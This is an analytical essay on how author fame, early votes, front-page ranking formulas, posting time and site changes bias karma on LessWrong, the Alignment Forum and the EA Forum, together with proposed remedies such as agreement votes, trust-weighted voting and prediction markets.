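Authors who have gained karma can also withdraw their vote on one of their own old posts and cast it again at its new strength. But these votes don't count toward the author's karma, so nobody can gain voting power by upvoting themselves. An EA Forum user who worried that more and more authors would upvote their own work listed four possible rules. The strictest would start every post at zero and stop authors from changing their own post's score.

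The other three routes can add far more than the automatic vote, because their effects multiply. Suppose 50 people open a newcomer's post and 10 percent of them give it a 2-point upvote. Readers add 10 points and the automatic vote adds 1, for a total of 11. Suppose a veteran with 25,000 karma publishes the same text. If notifications and familiarity double the number of readers, and goodwill raises the share who upvote to 15 percent, readers add 30 points and the automatic vote adds 10, for a total of 40. Only 9 of the veteran's 29 extra points come from the automatic vote.

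The readers' 30 points also count toward the veteran's karma total, which helps give the veteran a stronger vote on everyone's posts. Prominent newcomers can gain voting power quickly. Arepo had a 5-point strong vote on the EA Forum, and was close to 6, after fewer than a dozen top-level posts. If a familiar name helps authors earn karma, it also gives them some influence over which unknown authors get noticed.

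### A name that lowered a score

No published analysis seems to separate the effect of a LessWrong author's name from the quality of the writing. One user compared length with votes for posts by Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander, but warned that these two are superstars who don't represent other members. Ranking authors by average karma wouldn't answer the question either, because better authors ought to get more karma. A familiar name doesn't guarantee a high score, as Kaj Sotala's uneven scores show.

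The one case that users have discussed in detail involves notoriety. *Affordance Widths* (ialdabaoth, 2018) argues that people differ in how much of a behaviour others will accept from them. One job applicant can be very assertive without seeming arrogant, while another seems either weak or arrogant whatever they do. The post was a candidate in the first Annual Review. According to links below the post, a notice that LessWrong had banned its author went up on 13 December 2019, while the Review was under way. Several commenters mention accusations of abuse. When the results came out six weeks later, a reader said that voters had heavily downvoted the post because of who wrote it.

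The reviews of Ialdabaoth's post make it plausible that an author's reputation affects votes, but they also give other reasons for voting against the post. A moderator had asked reviewers to judge whether the idea was useful and ignore the site's reputation, promising a disclaimer if the post went into the planned book. Some still objected on grounds of reputation. One reviewer deliberately disregarded the author and complained that the post lacked a clear definition and used slanted language, but still thought the concept was important. Another critic strongly downvoted the post as a disguised complaint, and had formed a low opinion of the author long before seeing the accusations.

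The most interesting review argued that knowing the author helped readers understand the text. The reviewer would normally have ignored who wrote a post, but suspected that this one contained "a subtle trap": it encouraged people to see their problems as unavoidable when they should be looking for a way out. The reviewer also thought the author, ialdabaoth, had a personal motive for telling the story that way. Even if the reviewer was wrong about ialdabaoth, an author's history can point readers to a flaw they would otherwise miss.

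We can't tell from the vote total how many people voted against the author and how many against the text. At least five people voted for the post, since *2018 Review* reports that every candidate got that many positive votes. Its ordinary karma also stayed fairly high, probably because most readers had voted before the ban. LessWrong's listing for the day it appeared gives it 67 points, a higher score than six other posts from that day. The case makes it plausible that a name can affect a vote, but a ban is so extreme that we can learn almost nothing from it about the effect of ordinary fame.

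### Reviewers with and without names

In academic publishing, researchers have tested whether authors' names affect reviews by hiding them from some reviewers. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes one such experiment at a conference on web search and data mining. The researchers randomly split the reviewers into two equal groups and showed authors' names and institutions to only one. Every paper went to two reviewers from each group.

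Reviewers who could see the authors' names volunteered to review 22 percent fewer papers and leaned toward papers from top universities and companies. When a paper had a famous author, the odds of a positive review were 1.63 times as high if the reviewer could see the name, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 62 percent. The odds were 1.58 times as high for papers from a top university and 2.10 times as high for papers from a top company.

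However, the two groups didn't review a random selection of papers. Someone who saw the names could volunteer to review a paper because they admired its author's work, while someone in the other group had to go by the title and abstract. Critics later showed that this procedure, and the statistical test, could indicate a bias where there was none. *The role of author identities in peer review* mentions these concerns but lists other studies that found advantages for famous authors or top institutions.

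Earlier experiments are less consistent than that list suggests. Tomkins and colleagues describe one in which Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 journal submissions to reviewers who could or couldn't see the authors' names. Authors from the best and worst institutions did about equally well either way, but those from the middle did better when reviewers knew who they were. Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve published papers to the journals that had printed them, under invented names and institutions. Nine got a full review, and eight of those were rejected. Some of the eight might have been rejected under their real names too, because review decisions vary. When a large machine-learning conference sent some papers to two parallel committees, the results implied that a second round of reviewing would accept only 38 to 64 percent of the papers accepted in the first.

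In *Nobel and novice* (2022), Huber, Inoua and colleagues avoided both problems by sending one manuscript to hundreds of reviewers for a finance journal. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, a young researcher, wrote the manuscript. Each reviewer saw Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name. Of those who saw Smith's name, 23 percent recommended rejection, compared with 48 percent of those who saw no name and 65 percent of those who saw Inoua's.

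The team's design, also described in *Association Between Author Prominence and Peer Reviewers’ Willingness to Review*, separates the decision to review a paper from the judgement of its text. The team invited 3,299 people. When the invitation named Smith, 38.5 percent of those who answered agreed to review, compared with 30.7 percent when it named nobody and 28.5 percent when it named Inoua. For the rejection rates, the team compared reviewers who had all accepted an anonymous invitation and saw a name only on the manuscript. The difference in rejection rates therefore can't come from Smith's admirers volunteering to review his paper, though some reviewers dropped out after accepting.

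A Nobel laureate and an unknown are about as far apart in fame as two authors can be, so names should make much less difference between two ordinary LessWrong authors. The comparison also used only one paper, and the names may have suggested nationality as well as fame. Still, reviewers who saw Inoua's name were harsher than those who saw no name, so a newcomer can do worse under an unknown name than anonymously.

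Forum voting differs from peer review in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller. A reviewer has to finish the assigned paper and make a recommendation, whereas a LessWrong user can ignore a stranger's post, so a low opinion of an unknown name would usually lead to not voting. Voters can also see the current score, and in a small field they may know the author. On the other hand, a stranger on a forum can answer critics in the comments within the hour, and a good post doesn't compete for a fixed number of places. The effect on karma is probably in the same direction, but there is no good reason to expect it to be the same size.

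### Votes with the names hidden

The evidence closest to forum voting comes from an 89-week experiment by Taylor and colleagues on a site much like Reddit. The software randomly hid or showed the username above each comment, and the researchers recorded how more than 6,400 users responded to nearly 350,000 comments. Chand, Weiß and Gutzeit (2024) reran the analysis on the same data in *A Comment on Identity Effects in Social Media*.

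Commenters with better reputations got more upvotes even when their names were hidden, presumably in large part because they wrote better comments. Showing the names increased their advantage by 38 percent in the original analysis, so names accounted for 28 percent of the total advantage. Chand and colleagues estimated that share at 26 percent with the original method and 25 percent with an alternative one. Names mattered more for downvotes, where they accounted for about 60 percent of the protection that went with a good reputation.

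Both teams describe these percentages as shares of the variation in voting, which makes the effect of names sound much larger than it was. The whole model accounted for only about 7 percent of the variation in upvotes, so most of what led a given user to upvote a given comment had nothing to do with reputation. But small effects in the same direction add up when hundreds of people vote. Names also accounted for 45 percent of the upvoting advantage associated with reciprocity between two users. That could matter in agent foundations, where a few people write much of the work and many specialists know each other.

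A study of technical proposals suggests that well-known names help mainly by attracting attention. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open community that develops the protocols used to run the internet, announces new proposals by email. Some announcements happened to replace authors' names with "et al". In *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, Simcoe, Waguespack and Fleming used these omissions to study the effect of names. Participants paid more attention to proposals from high-status authors, and this attention had a surprisingly large effect on which proposals were published. There was little sign that participants favoured status for its own sake.

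Another version of the study, also called *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, reports that names explain up to two-thirds of the difference in publication rates between high- and low-status authors. The effect disappeared among proposals that had already passed a screening and received more attention than usual. If LessWrong works the same way, a name matters most when people decide what to open, and less to those who read the whole post.

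### A track record is evidence

Readers may still have good reason to look at names. Checking a long proof can take days, and an author whose last ten proofs held up is more likely to have got the eleventh right. On the Reddit-like site, people with good reputations did better even when voters couldn't see their names, which supports this.

The more carefully a reader has checked the work, the less the author's name should count. Suppose 60 percent of an established author's theory posts are sound, compared with 20 percent of newcomers' posts. A reader skims one of each, and both look convincing, as 80 percent of sound posts and 40 percent of unsound ones do. The reader should be 75 percent confident in the established author's post and 33 percent confident in the newcomer's. If both posts instead pass a step-by-step check that 95 percent of sound posts and 5 percent of unsound ones pass,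 the figures are 97 and 83 percent. A reader is therefore right to rely heavily on the name after only skimming, but needs it much less after checking the proof. This fits the IETF result, where names stopped mattering once people looked closely.

Someone who sees a post with 150 points can usually also see who wrote it. If many voters upvoted the post because they trusted the author, a reader who trusts it more because of both the name and the score has counted the author's track record twice. The voters may all have been reasonable, but their votes added less new information than a reader would infer from the total.

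An author's track record can also be a poor guide to a post on a different subject. If the record consists of karma, some of that karma may itself be due to the author's name.

### How to tell when a name counts too much

Well-known authors could get more karma because they write better posts, so a higher average wouldn't show that voters overrate them. A better test would take posts with equal karma, after subtracting the automatic votes, and have specialists rate them without seeing the names or scores. If the well-known authors' posts were worse on average than those by lesser-known authors, voters would be giving names too much weight. The weight would be about right if the two groups were equally good, and too little if the well-known authors' posts were better.

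A well-known name could raise a post's score by attracting more readers or by making each reader judge the post more kindly, and the researchers would again need readership figures to distinguish the two effects. Upvotes per reader wouldn't separate them completely, because an author's subscribers may be both more likely to read the author's posts and more inclined to like them. The Annual Review couldn't replace the specialists' ratings, because its voters see the names too.

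Hiding the authors' identities from specialists would be difficult. Tomkins and colleagues cite a study in which software identified who wrote anonymous papers 40 to 50 percent of the time, and 80 percent of the time for authors with at least a hundred earlier publications. A specialist in agent foundations might recognise an author from the notation alone. Each rater would therefore have to guess who wrote the post, so that the researchers could check whether the results changed when they excluded ratings from people who guessed correctly.

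## Do early votes, publication date and place on the page change the score?

Early votes, publication date and place on the page almost certainly change a post's score, though nobody appears to have measured by how much on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. Posts with more karma stay near the top of LessWrong's front page longer, so early votes bring extra readers, some of whom vote too. In experiments on other sites, seeing an early vote also changed how people voted. The publication date matters because the number of voters and the strength of their votes have changed over the years.

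### How the front page ranks posts

The current LessWrong has always sorted its front page with a formula from Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers. *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW* gives it as

score = karma ÷ (age + *b*)ᵃ

This score only sets the order of the posts. A larger *a* makes posts sink faster as they age, and *b* keeps a brand-new post from having an infinite score. The post doesn't give LessWrong's values for *a* and *b*, but on Hacker News *a* was 1.8 and *b* was two hours, according to *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013).

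Suppose a post has 20 karma two hours after publication, when its age plus *b* is 4 hours. For a day-old post, age plus *b* is 26 hours, or 6.5 times as much. With the Hacker News values, the day-old post needs 6.5 to the power 1.8, or about 29, times as much karma to rank equally with the newer one, which is roughly 580 points. If LessWrong used a gentler exponent of 1.2, the day-old post would need about 190 points, which most posts never get.

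Extra karma also keeps a post on the page longer. A post drops off the list when its score falls below a cutoff set by competing posts. Under the formula, doubling its karma raises its age plus *b* at that point by about 47 percent with an exponent of 1.8, or 78 percent with 1.2. More people see the post in the extra time and some upvote it, which keeps it there a little longer still. This feedback weakens as it goes because twice the karma gives less than twice the time, but posts higher on the page probably also get more clicks.

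LessWrong adjusts posts' karma by subject before ranking them. By default, the site boosts posts about rationality and about how the world works, so an alignment post needs more karma than a rationality post of the same age to rank as high. The developers introduced these boosts when AI posts seemed about to crowd out everything else. Users can also set their own boosts and penalties. Other sites make adjustments that are harder to see. The 2013 analysis of Hacker News found that the site was penalising 20 percent of its front-page stories.

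By default, LessWrong's list of latest posts shows only those that moderators have classed as "Frontpage", and a post keeps ageing while it waits for their decision. One author, several of whose AI safety posts had first gone up as personal blog posts, thought this could halve a post's karma. LessWrong could count a post's age from approval instead, but someone discussing the problem pointed out that delayed posts would then have an unfair advantage, because they would reach the front page with votes already cast by users who choose to see personal posts.

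The EA Forum has a similar problem. Users there complained that a few quick downvotes could push a new post off the front page before most people had seen it. A staff member agreed that this was "quite bad", because chance largely determined which posts got past about 10 karma. Many theory posts finish not far above that level.

### Curation and personal recommendations

LessWrong's moderators can bring a post more readers by curating it. They curate about three posts a week, and the site emails these to a list that had over 30,000 subscribers in January 2025. According to *LessWrong FAQ*, more than half of the subscribers usually open the email. If 15,000 people open it and one in 200 adds a normal 2-point vote, the post gains 150 points, more than the introduction to infra-Bayesianism has received in total. That rate is a guess, but a curated post's high karma may be partly a result of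 curation as well as a reason for it.

In April 2024 the LessWrong team began testing personalized recommendations. It explained in *LW Frontpage Experiments! (aka “Take the wheel, Shoggoth!”)* (2024) that the Hacker News formula shows almost only recent posts, whereas the best posts for a new user are unlikely to be from the past two weeks. An outside company's software chose posts for each user based on what they had read and voted on. In May the team randomly switched some users to a list of half recommendations and half the usual latest posts. It later made this list the default for logged-in users.

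In an early test of recommendation software on LessWrong, the test group clicked on posts 20 to 30 percent more often than the control group. The developers then found that the software had chosen the most clickbait-like posts, such as "If you weren't such an idiot...". Using votes didn't improve the recommendations, because voting was rare and users seemed to vote on clickbait at least as much as on newer posts. This is one developer's impression, and "clickbait" is partly a matter of taste. But evidence from LessWrong's own data is rare, and this suggests that votes share some of the faults of clicks.

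The team then required half the recommendations to be more than a year old and another 30 percent to be at least a month old. Users clicked less, but the team preferred the result. The developers also noticed that users voted much less on old posts, but weren't sure whether this meant that users valued those posts less. A theory post from 2019 could therefore find many new readers without gaining much karma.

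Personal lists also make karma harder to interpret. When everyone saw the same front page, two posts from the same week with similar karma probably had similar exposure. With personal lists, the software may have shown one mainly to people who like decision theory and the other to nearly everybody. The developers worried about a related problem, that users would no longer know what everyone else had seen.

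### Does seeing a vote change the next one?

A post's karma over any period is its number of readers multiplied by the average number of points each reader gives. Early votes can bring the post more readers by making it more visible. They can also raise the average points per reader through herding, if readers take a high score as a sign of quality.

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) separated the effect of early votes from the effect of placement in *Social Influence Bias*, which reports an experiment on a social news site. Over five months, they randomly gave some of 101,281 new comments one upvote, gave others one downvote, and left the rest alone. The first person to see an upvoted comment was 32 percent more likely to upvote it than the first person to see an untouched one. Better placement can't explain that difference, because both groups were already looking at a comment. By the end,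 the upvoted comments had scores 25 percent higher on average than the untouched ones.

The planted downvotes had no such lasting effect, because later users corrected them with upvotes. The herding appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, general news or humour. It is hard to say which of these subjects alignment theory most resembles. Its readers may be as technical as those who discuss IT, but they have fewer ways to find out that they are wrong.

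Similar trials on Reddit gave different results for downvotes. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2017) reports trials in which new posts and comments randomly received an upvote, a downvote or no vote. One upvote raised a post's final score by 11 percent on average and made it about 25 percent more likely to reach 2,000 points. One downvote lowered a post's score by 5 percent and a comment's by 37 percent, while an upvote on a comment had no clear effect. Reddit uses votes to rank posts, so these figures include the effects of both exposure and herding. That probably makes them closer to what would happen on LessWrong, but they can't show how much of the effect is due to readers' judgement.

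Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran a more elaborate experiment on a music website, with 14,341 participants and 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the songs. The others joined one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often people in the same world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds began with the same songs and no downloads, so the researchers could see how often the same songs became the most popular.

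Showing download counts made the popular songs more popular and the winners harder to predict. Both effects were stronger when the website listed the songs in order of downloads than when it arranged them at random in a grid. The songs that did best among people who saw no counts rarely did badly among those who did, and the worst rarely did well. Songs in between could finish at almost any rank. One that ranked 26th without counts came first in one group that saw counts and 40th in another.

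If karma works like this, it can separate excellent posts from terrible ones but is a poor guide to the order of those in the middle. Herding on LessWrong could be stronger than in these experiments, because a single strong vote there can outweigh several normal ones, and the author's automatic upvote means some posts start with a higher score than others. It could also be weaker, because people who have spent half an hour reading an argument may rely less on the score than people choosing a song. An EA Forum user suggested settling the question there with a bot that votes on new posts at random, but nobody appears to have built one.

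### Voting towards a deserved total

Users who vote towards the total they think a post deserves are doing the opposite of herding. For example, an EA Forum moderator might have downvoted a short post if it had 60 points, but not at its actual score of 1.

This habit can cancel out the effect of early votes. If everyone agrees that a post deserves 40 points, it will end near 40 whether it starts at 1 or 10, provided enough people vote. If people disagree, the total rises while most voters think it is too low and falls while most think it is too high. With votes of equal strength, it settles near the median of the totals voters think the post deserves.

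People are more hesitant to downvote than to upvote. In *LW Update 2018-07-01*, a LessWrong developer guessed that they were two to three times as hesitant. If voters who think a post's karma is too high vote only a third as often as those who think it is too low, upvotes and downvotes balance when three-quarters of voters think it is too high. The post then ends up with more karma than the typical voter wanted, but its first votes don't cause the excess.

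The 2013 experiment partly fits this model, since users corrected the planted downvotes but not the planted upvotes. Reluctance to downvote can explain why they let the planted upvotes stand, but not why the first person to see one was more likely to add another. At least some people were therefore following the vote they saw.

When readers vote to bring a post to the total they think it deserves, the post also needs enough voters to get there. If fifteen readers all think a theorem deserves 80 points but each adds only 2, it will end up at about 30. Once a popular essay reaches the total most people have in mind, further readers can approve of it without adding points. This offsets some of the advantage the essay gets from its larger readership, but it doesn't raise the theorem's score.

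The habit can cause herding if people judge the right total from the one displayed. A reader who can't check a proof may see 25 points, assume that better-informed people settled on that number, and not vote, which lets a few early voters set the score. One EA Forum user noticed that they tended to vote in whichever direction the crowd had already gone, and called it herding. Another sometimes didn't upvote posts with very low karma because they were vaguely embarrassed that they might be promoting something with a flaw they had missed. Readers of agent foundations have more reason than most to worry about missing a flaw.

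LessWrong users have also argued about whether karma is more informative when people vote towards the total they think a comment deserves or ignore its current score. A defender of voting towards a total said that if everyone ignored the score, mildly good comments would reach 80 points and mildly bad ones would sink to −80, which would make the site feel very punishing. A critic replied that opinions vary too much for this to happen and that people already save downvotes for serious offences. The critic wanted authors who got 25 points from ten votes to be able to conclude that the voters' average opinion was 2.5 points. That conclusion doesn't hold if some of the ten were voting towards a total. Since LessWrong has both kinds of voters and doesn't record who votes which way, neither way of reading a score is reliable.

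### Does the hour of posting matter?

There appears to be no published study of how posting hour or weekday affects karma on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or the EA Forum. Some authors believe that timing matters. One feared that a post they had worked hard on had been overlooked because it went up at the wrong time of day. A commenter instead blamed the opening, which hadn't made clear why anyone should read on. The commenter thought that good posts of this kind still reach readers by word of mouth, but more slowly, because the first burst of attention depends heavily on the title and opening paragraphs.

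The ranking formula gives the author's worry some support. If one author publishes at 10 p.m. and another at 8 the next morning, their posts are 12 hours and 2 hours old when most readers arrive at 10 a.m. With the Hacker News values, the older post needs 9.5 times as much karma to rank equally, or 4.5 times as much with an exponent of 1.2. The real disadvantage is probably smaller, because LessWrong has readers in many time zones and some will have voted overnight. The 10 p.m. post may also have faced less competition during the night.

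Studies of Reddit scores need to account for timing. Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Language of Approval*, analysed 11 million posts from 100 Reddit communities. After adjusting for when each post went up, who wrote it and where, they found that posts whose writing was clearer by one standard deviation had about 40 percent higher odds of a high score. Timing therefore doesn't fully explain the difference between high and low scores on Reddit, though clear writing isn't the same as good research.

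An experiment with language models suggests that a Reddit comment's circumstances help predict its karma but don't show what makes it good. *KARMA* (Scott and Roberts, 2026) used about 400,000 Reddit comments to train a model to predict which ones would score well compared with the comment they answered. A version that was also given details such as the community, time of posting and author predicted karma better than one given only the conversation.

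They then used these predictions to train other language models, rewarding each reply according to its predicted karma. The version given only the conversation predicted karma less accurately, but the models trained with it did substantially better on tests such as recognising humour. The extra details had apparently let the other version predict scores through shortcuts that had little to do with what a reply said. Because that version was given all the details together, the comparison can't show how much the time of posting contributed.

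The training also consistently made the models less truthful, even when they never saw any Reddit text. This suggests that karma is a poor measure of accuracy, at least on Reddit. But Reddit users upvote jokes far more than LessWrong users do, and the experiment used comments rather than long posts.

### Comparing karma from different years

Raw karma totals from different years aren't comparable. More people may have been around to vote on newer posts. When the EA Forum was growing quickly, one user noticed that 32 of its 50 highest-karma posts were less than a year old. Votes have also become stronger. Before late 2018, every vote on the EA Forum was worth 1 point, and the site doesn't seem to have reweighted old votes when it introduced the current system. Old comments often have one point per vote, such as 13 points from 13 votes, whereas a later post by the philosopher William MacAskill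 had over 500 points from about 250 voters. Votes continue to get stronger as long-standing users earn more karma.

Late votes distort the comparison in the opposite direction. Old posts used to disappear from view, but readers can now sort the whole archive by karma, so the posts already at the top keep getting new votes. One author recalled that a 2015 post, which other posts had linked to fairly often, had about 10 points for most of its history, then gradually rose to 59 over a couple of years after the new voting system came in.

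An EA Forum user tried to correct for the forum's growth with data up to March 2021. The method divides each post's karma by the average karma of all posts from the same month:

adjusted karma = post's karma ÷ mean karma of posts published that month

For example, if posts averaged 8 points in one month of 2015 and 40 points in one month of 2021, a post with 60 points from the first month would rank equally with a post with 300 points from the second. In the actual results, a post from 2014 came first and posts from 2015 took places 11 to 13, but most of the top 15 were still from 2020 and 2021.

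The method handles late votes poorly, because it compares a post with others from its month even if most of its karma arrived years later. The 2015 post that slowly rose to 59 points ranked second for its year on the adjusted list, though its author remembered it getting little attention at the time. A commenter also pointed out that the method ignores how widely scores vary. A score of 100 is extraordinary in a month when nearly every post gets between 10 and 30 points, but it may be unremarkable in a month with the same average and several huge hits. The commenter suggested counting standard deviations above the mean instead.

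Dividing by the mean also assumes that the average post is equally good every month. If many beginners join and publish weak posts that get 2 points each, the average falls and every good post from that month looks better. If the forum attracts better writers, the adjusted scores don't show the improvement.

Another user proposed dividing the same fixed amount of karma each month among posts, in proportion to the votes they received that month. This would correct for both late votes and stronger votes, but it needs a dated record of every vote. The EA Forum later added a simpler option that ranks posts by their karma relative to others published around the same time, so it presumably still favours old posts that gained votes late.

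LessWrong has also changed, and its users wrote about three times as many posts in 2024 as in 2018. So the karma gap between "Embedded Agents" and the 2025 infra-Bayesian paper announcement reflects seven years of changes to the site as well as the difference in difficulty. Comparing each post with other alignment posts from the same month would correct for much of this, but not for the late votes that "Embedded Agents" has probably gained from being on reading lists.

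## Can changes to voting and ranking correct the biases?

Some changes to voting and ranking can probably correct the biases, but the forums have tried only a few of the proposals, and nobody appears to have published a controlled test of any of them. Most would also do little for a mathematical post that only a handful of voters can assess, because they would mostly reorder posts that were already popular. A change would help such a post only if it showed the post to more people who could judge it or gave those people's votes more weight.

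### Agreement votes

People may upvote a comment because they find it valuable or only because they agree with it. LessWrong's developers tried to separate the two by adding an agreement vote that doesn't affect karma. They first experimented with voting in individual discussions, such as *Open Thread* (2022), then added agreement votes to all new comment threads in June 2022. The EA Forum copied the feature two months later. It is now moving to its own code, which will make copying features from LessWrong harder.

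With separate votes for quality and agreement, readers can reward a good argument for a conclusion they reject. One defender of this system thought a comment section with the most popular beliefs at the top was close to an echo chamber, and preferred one that rewarded thoughtful arguments for minority positions. An opponent wanted agreement to affect the order of comments, arguing that true comments are more worth reading. The defender granted that this made sense in a thread where someone just wants a question answered.

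It isn't clear how well voters separate karma from agreement. One user offered to bet that the two would move together in most cases. An EA Forum user who loved the new agreement vote also thought they usually did, and asked for a way to find comments with high karma that most voters disagreed with, since agreement can't explain their karma. Nobody seems to have published the correlation. Even a high correlation wouldn't prove that the feature had failed, because true comments are often useful.

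The second vote also makes it harder to vote and to read scores. Each vote has five settings, from strong downvote to strong upvote, so a voter chooses among 25 combinations. One user saw +8 karma and −9 agreement on their own comment, couldn't tell what that meant, and felt like leaving the site. GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to LessWrong, instead shows the ratio of agreeing to disagreeing votes, which is easier to read.

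LessWrong introduced agreement votes for comments but not for posts, so they don't directly affect a theory post's karma. Extending them to posts, as a user later suggested, wouldn't help much, because a reader who can't follow a proof can't say whether they agree with it. Agreement votes probably help theory most in the comments, where a specialist's comment pointing out a mistake in a popular post can keep high karma even if the post's admirers disagree with it.

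### Separating the topics everyone can judge

On the EA Forum, posts about the community got more karma than specialist posts because nearly everyone felt able to vote on them. The staff first subtracted points from these posts when ordering the front page. Users who discussed the penalty put it at 25 points, and one suggested 75 or 100. A fixed subtraction has little effect on the posts with the most karma. Whatever a post's age, subtracting 25 points halves its ranking score if it has 50 karma but lowers the score by only 8 percent if it has 300. Young also complained that the penalty gave authors a reason to avoid the "Community" label.

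In February 2023, *“Community” posts have their own section, subforums are closing, and more* (Lizka, Phadke and Clifford, 2023) announced a stronger measure. For about a month, community posts would appear in their own section further down the page. The staff decided in March to keep the section, after holding at least 20 interviews and receiving 45 survey responses. *Design changes and the Community section* describes the feedback as overwhelmingly positive. Engagement across the forum was 7 percent lower than in the previous month, which was within the limits the staff had set. They had worried that the section would hide important conversations, but a discussion of a *TIME* article still drew 159 comments.

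A commenter asked whether the team had considered an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users would have kept the old page. Without one, the staff couldn't tell what the section had caused, and they regretted not writing down predictions. Another reader wondered how making all community posts less visible could have improved the discussions without shrinking them.

The staff later collapsed the section by default and removed its comments from a feed of recent discussion. By May, community posts were getting a much smaller share of engagement than at their peak. *Forum update* (2023) considers it equally possible that the change or a natural lull caused this. Use of the whole forum was also falling from early 2023 onwards, according to *What are we doing about the EA Forum* (2025), so comparing activity before and after the change can't show what caused the drop. In a later randomised experiment,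 the team gave a third of users a "slower" front page that put more weight on karma and less on recency.

Someone also has to decide what goes in a separate section. The staff considered leaving organisations' updates about themselves on the main list, but this would have made the updates more visible than other people's criticisms of those organisations. They called the section a "bandaid" and kept looking for the causes of the problem.

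Moving a post changes how many people see it but not how many points each vote adds, so an author may still earn more karma by complaining about the site's font than by analysing a clinical trial. One user therefore suggested changing the value of votes by subject. Upvotes normally worth 2 and 6 points would add 1.33 and 4 on community posts, and 3 and 9 on subjects that get too few votes. This would affect authors' incentives directly, but it would also give them more reason to argue about how posts are labelled.

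Another suggestion was to consider what share of a post's votes are upvotes. If all votes have equal strength, a post with 50 upvotes and 30 downvotes has the same karma as one with 20 upvotes and no downvotes. The change would favour a theorem that its few readers all liked, but it would also favour bland posts that nobody disliked. When only three people have voted, even unanimous upvotes are weak evidence of quality.

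The most useful change to voting and ranking for theory is to rank posts within each subject and then combine the rankings. A theorem with 40 points that ranked first in agent foundations could then appear beside an essay with 300 points that ranked first in a more popular subject. The subjects would have to be narrow, since a theorem ranked against every post about AI would still place below the readable essays. In a narrow subject, though, one or two strong votes could decide the order.

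### Counting the votes of chosen people

A site could change whose votes a reader sees instead of how much weight each topic gets. Young proposed that the Centre for Effective Altruism, which ran the EA Forum, pick about 50 accounts and offer a ranking based only on their votes. He gave this 10 out of 10 for ease and 7 for closeness to an ideal ranking. Letting readers choose the voters got 8 for closeness but only 2 for ease. These scores are Young's guesses, and he didn't test either system.

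A commenter on *Improving Karma*, another copy of Young's post, wanted trust to spread from the chosen accounts to the people they upvote, getting weaker at each step. Google's PageRank similarly gives more weight to links from web pages that are themselves well linked. The commenter also suggested grouping people who vote alike and letting readers choose which groups to count.

Volunteers had by then built a working prototype called EigenKarma. It gives every user a personal network of trust based on their upvotes, with no overall score, unlike the system of the same name that LessWrong's developers once planned. Suppose, in a simplified version, that a reader gives three-quarters of their upvotes to a specialist, and that trust halves at each further step. The specialist's vote on a new theorem counts as 0.75 for this reader. If the specialist gives a fifth of their own upvotes to a little-known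 mathematician, that mathematician's vote counts as 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.075. Votes from people outside the reader's network count as zero, however many there are.

This proposal could help dense mathematical posts more than the others would, because a reader who can't check a proof could see what a few people who can check it thought. But it treats an upvote for someone's writing as trust in their judgement of other people's writing. One EA Forum user said they would hesitate under this system to upvote an excellent point by someone with terrible judgement, and noted that readers can't see how the people they upvote cast their own votes.

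Others feared that EigenKarma would create bubbles and keep newcomers out. It also weakened privacy, since someone could open a new account, upvote one person, and see roughly whom that person trusted. If everyone sees a different score, nobody knows what the community as a whole has noticed. A defender answered that a forum could show everyone the scores from its moderators' point of view, but that would give the moderators much more power over what people read.

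The volunteers tested EigenKarma on Discord and in a few small communities. They were looking for $75,000 to pay the lead developer for a year, and the project's presenter hadn't yet talked to LessWrong's developers about EigenKarma. A commenter who had meant to work on the project later called it "basically abandoned". So there is no evidence about whether EigenKarma ranked posts better than ordinary karma.

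Alignment Forum karma is the closest system in regular use, although it gives every reader the same score. In the first Annual Review, only Alignment Forum users put "Are Minimal Circuits Daemon-Free?" in their top ten, which suggests that the choice of voters can change how theory ranks. In agent foundations, however, the few trusted voters may be the author's colleagues, and a total from five of them depends heavily on who happened to read the post.

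### Forecasting the Annual Review

Young was most enthusiastic about ranking new posts by forecasts of how they would do in a later review. He gave this idea 10 for ease and 9 for closeness to the ideal. The forecasts would come from a prediction market, where people bet on an outcome and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. A site could then promote a post that traders expected readers to value later, even if it had little karma now. This is meant to counter the effect of early excitement on karma, which a later vote also partly corrects.

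Young built a small version in September 2022. *Forum ranking system prototype* lists entries to a contest about new charitable causes in order of their market prices. He had to update the order by hand and conceded that this ranking wasn't very valuable, but he wanted a test run for cases where people would care more about the results.

LessWrong has tried the forecasting part on a much larger scale. When a post reaches 100 karma, a bot opens a market on Manifold, a play-money prediction site, on whether it will finish in the top 50 of LessWrong's Annual Review. Each market starts at 14 percent, which is a sensible average because *The LessWrong team was selling dollars for 86 cents* counts 364 posts from 2024 with at least 100 karma, and 50 is about 14 percent of 364.

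The trader who made that count found many markets where nobody had traded. The price was still 14 percent for obituaries, a fundraising appeal and April Fools' jokes, which people had upvoted for reasons that had little to do with lasting value. A bet against such a post costs 86 units of play money and pays 100 if the post misses the top fifty. When traders make these bets, the forecast corrects for karma that doesn't reflect lasting value.

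Traders have little reason to bet on these markets. Even when users could exchange the play money for dollars, a correct bet on a market no one else had bet on earned about ten cents, and a trader who bets on a new post may wait more than a year for the result. Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a listing of LessWrong's markets, shows the bot still opening markets for posts from 2026. One of these, on "No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet", had nine traders and a price of 8 percent. Others on the list had five to seven traders. A few well-informed traders can be enough to set an accurate price, but with so few people trading, an inaccurate price can also go uncorrected.

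LessWrong doesn't appear to order its front page by these forecasts. If it did, the forecasts could become partly self-fulfilling, because a post with a high forecast would get more readers, and widely read posts tend to do better in the Review.

LessWrong opens markets only on posts with high karma, so they can only change the ranking of posts that are already popular. Neither "Basic Inframeasure Theory", with 41 points, nor the 2025 infra-Bayesian paper announcement, with 80, would get one. Opening a market for every post would create more than 4,000 a year, most of them with no traders. The markets also predict the opinion of Review voters, few of whom can assess a theorem even a year later. For agent foundations, it would be better to predict how Alignment Forum users will vote, and to let any of them open a market on a post with low karma.

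### Voting without names or scores

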